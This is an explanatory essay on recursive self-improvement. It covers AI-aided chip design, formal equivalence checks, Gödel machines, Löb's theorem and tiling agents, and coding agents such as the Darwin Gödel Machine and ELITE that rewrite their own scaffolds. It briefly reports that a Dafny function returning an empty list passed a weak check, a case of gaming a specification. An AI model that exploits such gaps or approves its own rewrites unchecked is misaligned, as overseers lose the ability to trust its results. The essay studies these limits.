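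AlphaEvolve's first, modest contribution to a TPU was to remove some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google's designers confirmed that the result was correct, but software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design TPUs and had put another of the system's circuits into the next generation.

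OpenAI has since published larger gains. Its model rewrote the code for blocks of AMD's next flagship graphics processor, a type of chip that also runs AI models. For each rewrite, the model used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip design software, to verify that the block behaved as before and to estimate its power use, speed and area. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, but the new versions were up to 14 per cent better on a combined measure of power use, speed and area. OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture, and has also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU.

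OpenAI had earlier used its models to improve Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. It estimates that their changes reduced the area of the basic circuit elements by about 13 per cent in one calculating unit and 10 per cent in another, and it confirmed the changes on manufactured chips. One redesigned multiplier was about 15 per cent smaller and produced its result after one clock cycle instead of two. Because the result arrives sooner, the new circuit doesn't behave exactly like the old one. An equivalence check has to allow for the new timing, and the surrounding circuits have to be able to handle it.

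Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the Jalapeño savings apply to individual blocks rather than whole chips, and that a 14 per cent gain in AMD's blocks doesn't make the whole processor 14 per cent faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI has not said which models it used, which would make the results hard for an outsider to repeat.

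In a separate test, OpenAI asked five models to speed up two small open-source processors. It checked the designs by simulation, which covers only the cases it runs, and scored any failing design zero. It then asked the models to design the same processors from written requirements, and all five scored higher. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because the requirements allowed the models to omit features of the originals, such as performance counters and some instructions. A similar gap in the specification allowed the Dafny function that always returned an empty list to pass its check. A full equivalence check against the original processor would have rejected a design with missing instructions.

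### Which parts of an AI system have an exact check

Exact checks cover some changes to almost every part of an AI system, but rarely all of them.

| Part | Changes with an exact check | Changes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None that make the network more capable | Further training |
| Scaffold | Repairs to functions with a clear specification, such as the one that trims conversations | New prompts, new tools and new ways of dividing up a task |
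| Serving code and kernels | Faster code with the same outputs, apart from rounding | Approximations that give up some accuracy for speed |
| Training code | Faster code for the same calculation | New learning methods |
| Training data | Removing exact duplicates; rejecting invalid proofs | Choosing the examples that teach the network most |
| Chip design | Rewritten circuits with the same behaviour | New functions, or a different balance between memory and calculation |

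An equivalence check can't help make the weights more capable, because a network that must give the same outputs as the old one can't give better ones. Checking for better outputs would require a specification of them for every question anyone might ask, and nobody has one. If somebody could write that specification as a program that produced the right answers, the program would already be the more capable system.

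Developers therefore compare networks by their scores on samples of tasks. A search can also use these scores, but a high score on the sample doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal signals. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible performance. But in a typical run, results on examples outside the search lagged behind the score it was optimising, and the researchers had to find out why before they ran a larger search. A proof of equivalence can't fail in this way, because it covers every input.

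The second premise therefore holds for the code and circuits that carry out an AI system's calculations, but not for the weights, which mainly determine its ability.

### Cheaper computation and more capable models

Critics can object that these changes make a system faster or cheaper to run but not smarter. A model running on a better kernel gives the same answers sooner, so the improvements it proposes will be no better than before. Yudkowsky's compiler stopped improving for the same reason.

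Developers can use cheaper computation to make AI systems more capable, by training a model for longer, training a larger one, or letting it search through more possibilities. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind says this lets more tasks run on the same machines, and some of those tasks may be further searches. If one proposal in a thousand is good, 300 proposals have a 26 per cent chance of including an improvement. If the price of computation halves, the same money pays for 600 proposals, and the chance rises to 45 per cent even though each proposal is no more likely to be good.

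This reply is sound, but its strength depends on how large the savings are and which work they apply to. Shortening a training run by 1 per cent frees enough computing time for about 1 per cent more training. The gains on Jalapeño don't directly reduce the cost of training, because OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models and still depends on Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño can make it cheaper to run existing models, including when they search for improvements or generate training data.

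Savings from optimising the same calculation on the same chip also run out. In one test on Jalapeño, OpenAI's models worked on the software for an attention calculation. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the software's performance rose from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours. This made it about 287 times as fast, but its speed can rise by at most another 12 per cent or so. CryptOpt's progress also slowed. It was roughly logarithmic in the number of changes tried, so each doubling of that number brought roughly the same gain.

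A different method of calculation can reduce the work required, and it may still be possible to check its correctness exactly. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of individual numbers, instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. This broke a 56-year-old record, but it saves only 2 per cent of the multiplications in Strassen's method. A computer can confirm that such a method is correct by checking 4,096 equations exactly.

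A better chip raises the theoretical limit but takes much longer to arrive. OpenAI took nine months to go from the first circuit code for its Jalapeño chip to a design ready for manufacture. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this used to take 18 months to two years. He credits the speedup to talented engineers working with AI and says that AI did not replace them. Even at the faster pace, most of a year passes before a model that improves a circuit, or that model's successor, can run on the resulting chip.

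## What can and cannot be proved about a system's own successor

An equivalence check works only if the new version of a program should behave like the old one. A more capable successor has to behave differently, so a self-improving system would need a proof that the new version will do better. A system that found such a proof before each change could rewrite itself repeatedly without getting worse, if its assumptions were true. Theorists have designed such a machine, and logicians have found limits on what it could prove.

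### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical theory can contain statements about itself. The machine works as follows:

1. Its programmers write axioms, the statements from which all its proofs start. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the initial code is, how the outside world may respond, and what each action costs.
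2. They add a utility function, a formula that scores how well things go. A typical one is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
3. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. The two run side by side.
4. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites. For each one it looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a stated time gives higher utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
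5. When it finds a proof and the stated time has not yet passed, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The code has to contain a description of itself. The apparent circularity isn't a problem, since programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code.

Step 4 compares making the rewrite with continuing to search, which includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is the best available given those axioms and its utility function. A rewrite that would spoil later improvements fails the comparison, because the utility function also counts the effects of those improvements. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores better under the old one.

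Some of these proofs could be short. If a rewrite makes one part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine only needs to prove that the rewrite increases utility, not calculate by how much.

### Why no Gödel machine has run at useful scale

Finding the proofs would take far too long. The initial searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them in proportion to their probability. A program of *l* instructions, each chosen from a set of K, has a probability of 1/Kˡ. If the shortest program that finds the right proof has 50 instructions from a set of 20, the search takes about 20⁵⁰, or 10⁶⁵, times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task, but it is already far too large. Yampolskiy (2015) also judges the approach infeasible in practice in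 his survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

Recent progress helps the proof search most, because a language model trained on proofs would make much better guesses. It helps less with the axioms. To prove that new weights would serve users better, a coding agent would need axioms about what users ask and how they react to its answers. Schmidhuber replies that axioms can express uncertainty, for example by assigning probabilities to a range of possible worlds. That is correct, but nobody has written axioms of this kind that would allow such a proof. If the axioms are too weak, the machine never changes itself, and if they are false, it can prove that a harmful change is useful.

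The machine must also reason about code that is still running. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink had written a system called Sleight, in which a program can inspect and change its own running state at any of about 50 million points per second, and he considered the problem of access solved. But automatic provers usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, and here it includes the prover's own changing memory. Steunebrink was still working on a description of the system's operation that the system itself could use. He doubted that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait, and expected that people would have to teach, test and correct it, much as they do with children.

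The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, also rewrites its own code, but it uses tests instead of proofs.

### Rice's theorem

Gödel also proved in 1931 that any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic has some true statements that cannot be proved in it. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine would have to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. Henry Gordon Rice published a related theorem in 1953, which Yampolskiy counts among the obstacles to RSI. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

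The function that returns the last n messages of a conversation shows why. Let P be any program that takes no input:

```python
def last_messages(msgs, n):
    P()
    return msgs[-n:] if n > 0 else []
```

The last line is correct for every n from zero upwards, so the whole function is correct if P stops. If P runs forever, the function never returns. A procedure that could decide correctness for every program could therefore also decide whether any given P stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

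The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A proof is easy for the version without the call to P. A checker can also accept only programs that come with a valid proof, though it will then reject some correct ones. Yampolskiy writes that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as intelligence, but this is true only of a test that must work on every program. He grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. A self-improving system could likewise write its successors in a style that makes proofs easier. It would have to reject any good successor for which it found no proof.

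The best-known such proof is for the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its C code meets an abstract specification for every possible input. The proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and a small amount of hand-written machine code worked correctly. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the team had to verify only one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

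A self-improving system would need a new proof after every change. Yampolskiy suspects that proving slightly altered code correct is easier than proving it from scratch. The work on seL4 supports this, though even small changes can require a lot of proof work. When the team added a new kind of access right, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, repairing the proof took about one person-year.

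### Löb's theorem

A second theorem applies when a system reasons about its own proofs. Let T be a theory that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". T is sound if everything it proves is true, which means that □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") holds for every statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove □φ → φ, which says that φ is true if T proves it, only if T can prove φ itself. For example, if φ is the false statement "0 = 1" and T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it can prove anything.

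The proof uses a method of Gödel's to construct a statement ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", written □ψ → φ.

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, it can also prove □ψ, because checking a finished proof is a simple calculation. From ψ and □ψ it gets φ. T can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Together, steps 1 and 2 show that T proves □ψ → φ.
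4. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

### An agent that has to approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) showed why this matters for self-modification. It considered an agent with a goal G that takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b achieves G, written b → G. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor of the same design.

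Suppose the agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The successor may be better at finding proofs, so the agent can't predict what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list reasoning about such successors as a research problem under the name "Vingean reflection". All the agent knows is that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G. To conclude that the successor will achieve the goal, the agent has to get from "T proves b → G" to "b → G", whatever b turns out to be. In symbols it needs

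□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b. If T proves this, Löb's theorem implies that T also proves b → G for every b. The agent could then prove that every action achieves its goal, including destroying the thing it should protect, and it would approve them all. If T does not prove it, this line of argument gives the agent no way to approve the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy.

A Gödel machine has the same difficulty if it changes its proof searcher and continues to rely on proofs afterwards. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that any rewrite the machine accepts is good by the machine's own standards, but not that the machine can find a proof for any such change to its proof searcher. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle for this reason.

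The obstacle applies to approving a successor in advance. If the successor must instead submit each proof before it acts, the old checker can verify the proof step by step and establish b → G directly, without assuming that T is sound. Under this arrangement, the system can change everything except its checker, but the old checker must check every important decision.

### Weaker theories and probabilities

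An agent can approve its successor in advance if the successor uses a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can prove that a successor using T₁ will only act on true conclusions. But each generation loses one level, so an agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can approve a line of 1,000 successors, and the last of them can't approve another.

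Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered theories that contain an unspecified number of remaining steps. Each successor uses a theory of the same form with one fewer step remaining, so the line of successors never reaches a fixed last member. But the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, and the agent doesn't know how many.

Herreshoff found a third approach, an endless sequence of theories, each of which lets its user treat the next as sound, subject to a technical condition. This leads to the "procrastination paradox". Suppose the goal is for somebody to eventually press a button. Each agent can prove that its successor will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. Yampolskiy notes that a self-improving system could delay a useful change forever in the same way.

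Löb's theorem applies to proof, so an agent might avoid the obstacle by accepting less than certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. This alone does not show that such agents would approve good successors, but the paper sketches basic results to that effect for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

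The most developed theory of probabilities for mathematical statements is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Their algorithm treats each probability as a market price and sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm comes to assign high probability to the consistency of its own theory. Roughly speaking, it also comes to rely on its future probabilities, so if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it assigns about 90 per cent now. This is close to the trust that a self-modifying agent needs. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the algorithm can remain wrong, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

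### Milawa's eleven levels

The theorem prover Milawa has replaced its own proof checker with verified extensions ten times in a row. Jared Davis described it in his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin. Its trusted core is about 2,000 lines of Lisp code. At first it accepts only very small logical steps, so a proof of anything interesting becomes enormous.

To replace the checker, a user writes a new one that accepts larger steps and then proves this statement:

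If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then a proof of φ exists that the original checker would accept.

The current checker verifies the proof of this statement, and the core then switches to the new checker. Davis did this ten times, which gave eleven levels. The second level accepts whole steps of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The ninth and tenth accept rewriting, which replaces an expression with an equal one. The eleventh accepts proofs by induction and the remaining methods that users rely on. Several levels in between bring less benefit themselves and mainly prepare for later ones.

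Milawa was faster at the higher levels because the proofs were shorter and so took less time and memory to check. It could not prove any new theorems, because each switch to a new checker required that everything the new checker accepts already have a proof that the first checker would accept, however long.

Löb's theorem was not an obstacle for Milawa because the required statement is about which proofs exist and doesn't claim that their conclusions are true, so Milawa never had to prove itself sound. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved the core sound, down to the machine code that runs it, but they used a separate prover, HOL4, whose logic is stronger.

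Milawa shows that a program can become much more practical through a series of verified changes to its own checker. It isn't an example of recursive self-improvement, since Davis designed the levels and worked out the proofs with help from software. An AI system with human-level skill at formal verification might be able to do that work, but the resulting checker would still accept the same theorems as the original.

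### Better search and wider reach

In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) gives a general form of this distinction between finding solutions more easily and being able to solve something new. Lu describes each version of an agent by what counts as a correct solution, what information and permissions the agent may use, and a checker that makes the final decision on whether a solution passes. The agent's "native reach" is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under its default permissions. Its "frontier" is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under at least one set of permissions its rules allow.

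Lu's main theorem compares an old version with its successor under two conditions. First, the successor's checker accepts a task on the basis of a record of work only if the old checker would have too. Second, every record the successor may use by default is one the old version could have been permitted to use. If both hold, the successor's native reach lies within the old version's frontier, so a successor that can natively solve a task outside that frontier must break at least one of the conditions. Lu calls the result elementary, and it does follow almost directly from the definitions. It is useful mainly because it specifies what evidence a claim of new capability requires beyond a higher benchmark score.

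Lu tested the distinction on an agent that repairs small logic programs. Each program combines yes-or-no inputs in a tree, using AND, OR or XOR ("one or the other but not both") at each junction. Every junction starts as AND. With eight inputs, the old rules let the agent change only the four junctions next to the inputs, which allows 3⁴ = 81 different programs. The new rules let it change all seven, which allows 3⁷ = 2,187. Under the new rules, an agent that tried programs blindly called the checker 1,094 times on average before it found the right one. An agent that remembered the inputs on which earlier programs had failed needed only 10.42 calls. Both agents could solve the same tasks. Computing time fell proportionally less than the number of calls, because the second agent still had to compare each candidate with the remembered failures.

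The change in permissions extended what the agent could solve. One target program returns yes if all the inputs in the left half are yes, or all those in the right half are. No search method could have found this program under the old rules, because they required the top junction to remain AND. If all the left inputs are yes and all the right ones are no, the target returns yes. But the right half of the tree returns no, because AND, OR and XOR all return no when both their inputs are no, so the AND at the top also returns no.

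The theorem assumes that both versions have the same definition of a correct solution and that their checkers never accept a wrong one. Lu's experiment used no neural network, and Lu says the results place no limit on how fast practical systems can improve. The results also matter less for a coding agent that may write any program. Almost every task with a checkable solution already lies within such an agent's frontier, so nearly all the progress people care about would count as better search, and even a very large increase in ability could leave the frontier unchanged.

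### Computational limits

Yampolskiy's survey collects many more arguments that self-improvement must stop somewhere. Some are correct but concern limits that are still far off, such as the physical limits on how fast any computer can run. Others concern particular tasks. Checkers, for example, has been solved, so no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. Yampolskiy also argues that many hard problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. The second claim is too strong, because better algorithms can also produce better approximations.

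A result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney appears more serious. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. If a self-improving program receives no outside information and makes no random choices, anyone can reproduce its nth version from the first version and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites can add only about 20 bits of complexity. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

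But complexity in this sense doesn't measure ability. AlphaZero's training program is short and, apart from random numbers, it determines the weights of a network that plays chess at a superhuman level. The network therefore has low algorithmic complexity, although training it took a huge amount of computation. Real systems also take in new information whenever they run an experiment or read a user's request.

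Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a program can never make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. If the program can rewrite itself and then solve the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. The argument works only if "can solve" ignores time. A rewrite that cuts the time needed from a thousand years to an hour is still an improvement for the system's users.

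He also argues that a system would need all its memory to hold a model of itself and would have none left for the result. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat a similar difficulty as basic to any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, since its model of the world has to fit inside that world. This does rule out a complete simulation of oneself, but a proof doesn't require one. The seL4 team proved facts about every possible run of their program without simulating each one.

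Accumulating errors are a more practical worry. Small faults that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and later versions may build on them. If each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance that 1,000 changes introduce none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Repeated checking can reduce this risk. Suppose a checker accepts a bad change at most one time in three, and each check is independent. Lu shows that a majority vote over N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). At that rate, 209 checks per decision are enough to keep the chance of accepting any bad change below 1 per cent over 1,000 decisions. Asking the same language model 209 times would not make the checks independent, because it would probably make the same mistake each time. A valid formal proof needs only one check, but it covers only the property in its specification.

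### Proving that a successor is more capable

A system can often prove that a change preserves a property, because the property is already known. It might prove, for example, that the new code gives the same outputs, never opens a file outside a certain folder, or accepts only theorems that the old checker could have accepted. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed version of his machine that adopts any rewrite that it can prove makes things no worse, but such a machine could rewrite itself forever without improving.

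To prove that a change raises capability, the system needs an exact definition of "more capable". This is possible when the aim is to run faster, or to allow a particular program that the old rules excluded, as in Lu's experiment. General ability has no such definition. Yampolskiy asks how anyone should compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. He also points out that a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do.

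A change can be a provable improvement by a system's own utility function and still leave the system unable to improve again. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world in which a Gödel machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. There, the machine might correctly prove that it should delete most of its software, including the proof searcher it uses to find improvements.

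An AI system with human-level skill at formal verification could therefore prove that a new scaffold keeps to its file permissions and never loses a message. But it would have to test the scaffold on real tasks to find out whether the scaffold makes it better at research.

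## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores better

A self-improving agent that can't prove a new scaffold is better can still test it by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting how many each one solves. Since 2025 researchers have built several coding agents that work this way. They need only a test score to change their code, whereas the original Gödel machine needed a proof. A score is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the sampled tasks and may be wrong even about those. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement, with formal proof at the top, tests in between, and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger improvement.

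Most of the experiments use two benchmark families, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people screened to remove unsolvable tasks, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder version with larger programs. Polyglot contains shorter exercises in six programming languages.

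### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system of this kind. It used a language model to improve programs, and then applied the same procedure to the program that did the improving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, objected that the tasks used to score such systems don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. They therefore built a coding agent and scored it on coding, since rewriting its own code is also a coding task. On SWE-bench, their machine works as follows:

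1. The archive, a store of agents, starts with a single simple agent. It consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.
2. The machine draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
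4. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents then attempt another 140.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The machine then returns to step 2.

In step 2, an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

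1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 for an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children. The machine therefore keeps returning to agents with few children, in case one of them leads to a better agent.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The machine had added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that always discarded the weaker version would have lost that line.

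Zhang and colleagues also tested the machine by disabling or changing one part at a time. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

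The second row bears on the fourth premise, that improvements make further improvements easier. When the original agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench. The other 11 points of the full machine's gain came from letting improved agents do the editing. Improved agents also broke their children less often. In the full machine, 51.3 per cent of children could still edit code, against 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every edit.

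This is real evidence of a recursive effect, but it comes from very few runs, and the runs being compared did not cost the same. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. Results on Polyglot were stable, though, with a mean of 40.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three full runs.

The machine changed only its scaffold. Claude's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children all stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues say a future version could rewrite the program that trains its model, but they did not attempt this because of the computing it would require. Changing the scaffold can still make a large difference. With the best SWE-bench scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, against 19 per cent with the original scaffold. The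 same model gained only 1.2 points from the scaffold the machine had developed on Polyglot with a different model, o3-mini.

### Choosing which agents and edits to build on

An agent's own score does not always predict how good its descendants will be. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology published in 2025, therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such systems, reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of this measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the Huxley–Gödel Machine has to estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

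It does this by adding up the successes *s* and failures *f* of the whole clade and drawing a random number whose average is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The agent with the highest random draw becomes the next parent. Suppose an agent solved 2 of 10 tasks and its children solved 18 of 30. Based on its own results alone, its draw would average 0.25. But the draw is based on its clade, meaning the agent and its children together, which solved 20 of 40 tasks, so it averages 0.5. Agents with few results still have a chance of being chosen because their draws vary more.

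Both machines give the editor one failure at a time, although the archive holds many. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but gives the editor two records to compare. The records show either one agent attempting two tasks or two agents from different lines attempting the same task. Suppose a task fails because one of the ten scaffold parts it depends on is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and uses only two of those ten parts, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The comparison doesn't help if the two failures have different causes.

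Liu and colleagues gave the two machines the same starting agent, fairly small model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and budget of 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley machine raised the score from 68.3 to 73.3 per cent and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3, a lead of three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Huxley machine raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2. The Mendel agent from the Polyglot run also beat the starting agent on two benchmarks that were not used in the search, by 10 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The Huxley agent lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few independent runs.

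Testing uses the most resources in all these searches, so it would help to know which edits are good before running them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict an edit's value with a simple formula. Its inputs are the parent's score and eight numbers taken from a language model's representation of the edit. In each run, they first measured the value of 96 edits and fitted the formula to the results. At each later step, the agent proposed eight edits, and the system built and tested only the one with the highest predicted value.

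The formula's predictions matched the measured values only weakly. On edits left out of the fitting, Darzi and colleagues found a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, over twelve runs with GPT-4o, the final agents solved 87.0 per cent of unseen problems from HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. The original agent solved 81.2 per cent, and agents chosen by the Huxley machine's selection rule, using the same number of tests, solved 85.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the lead over the Huxley rule runs from −0.87 to 4.70 points, so the true difference could be zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods had nearly the same HumanEval+ scores, 86.6 and 86.5 per cent.

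### Improvement without a benchmark

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed benchmark tasks from the search altogether in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In their system, ELITE, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of the parent version. Simple programs then check that each copy compiles, starts and still has the required interfaces. The model reads the copies that pass, decides which of their changes would work together and writes those into a single new agent. The new agent replaces the parent only if it passes a stricter set of checks.

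In one case, a copy had learned to read a program's entire output, and another had learned to report whether the program had ended with an error. ELITE put both changes into the next agent, whereas a method that kept only the better copy would have lost one of them.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same original agent. The two older machines used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search, while ELITE was given none of them. The scores are averages over three runs.

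| | Original agent | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (same 60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Duration of the search | – | 43.2 hours | 15.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Cost of the search | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The Darwin and Huxley agents improved by more than 26 points on the tasks that had guided their search and hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, so much of their gain was probably specific to those tasks. But some of the difference between benchmarks must have another cause, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without having seen it. In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues had a variant of ELITE test its seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and keep the best copy instead of combining them. This variant reached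 91.7 per cent on Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, which supports the view that selecting agents by their scores on certain tasks produces gains specific to those tasks. They ran this variant only once.

ELITE still depends on checking. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks for whether the agent compiles and runs, its average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 per cent, below the original agent's 62.7. These checks stop a broken agent from becoming the parent of all later ones, but they don't measure how well an agent repairs bugs.

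ELITE also improved an agent that used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, with an established public scaffold, mini-swe-agent. Over ten rounds, it raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, again without changing the model's weights.

Most of the gain came early in the one DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail. ELITE accepted five new agents over ten rounds. The first raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent, and the other four together added only 5 points, with two temporary falls. The later steps should have been larger if each improvement made the next one easier, but a score above 80 per cent has little room to rise, and the remaining tasks are usually the hardest.

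### When self-revision levels off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a criterion for when such gains must run out. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Suppose an agent starts at quality V₀, no change it can reach would take it above B, and it gains η₁ in the first round, η₂ in the second, and so on. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

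An agent that starts at 60 per cent and can't exceed 90 can gain a full point in at most 30 rounds, after which its gains must be smaller. It can keep gaining at a steady rate only if the set of changes it can reach keeps growing and B rises with it.

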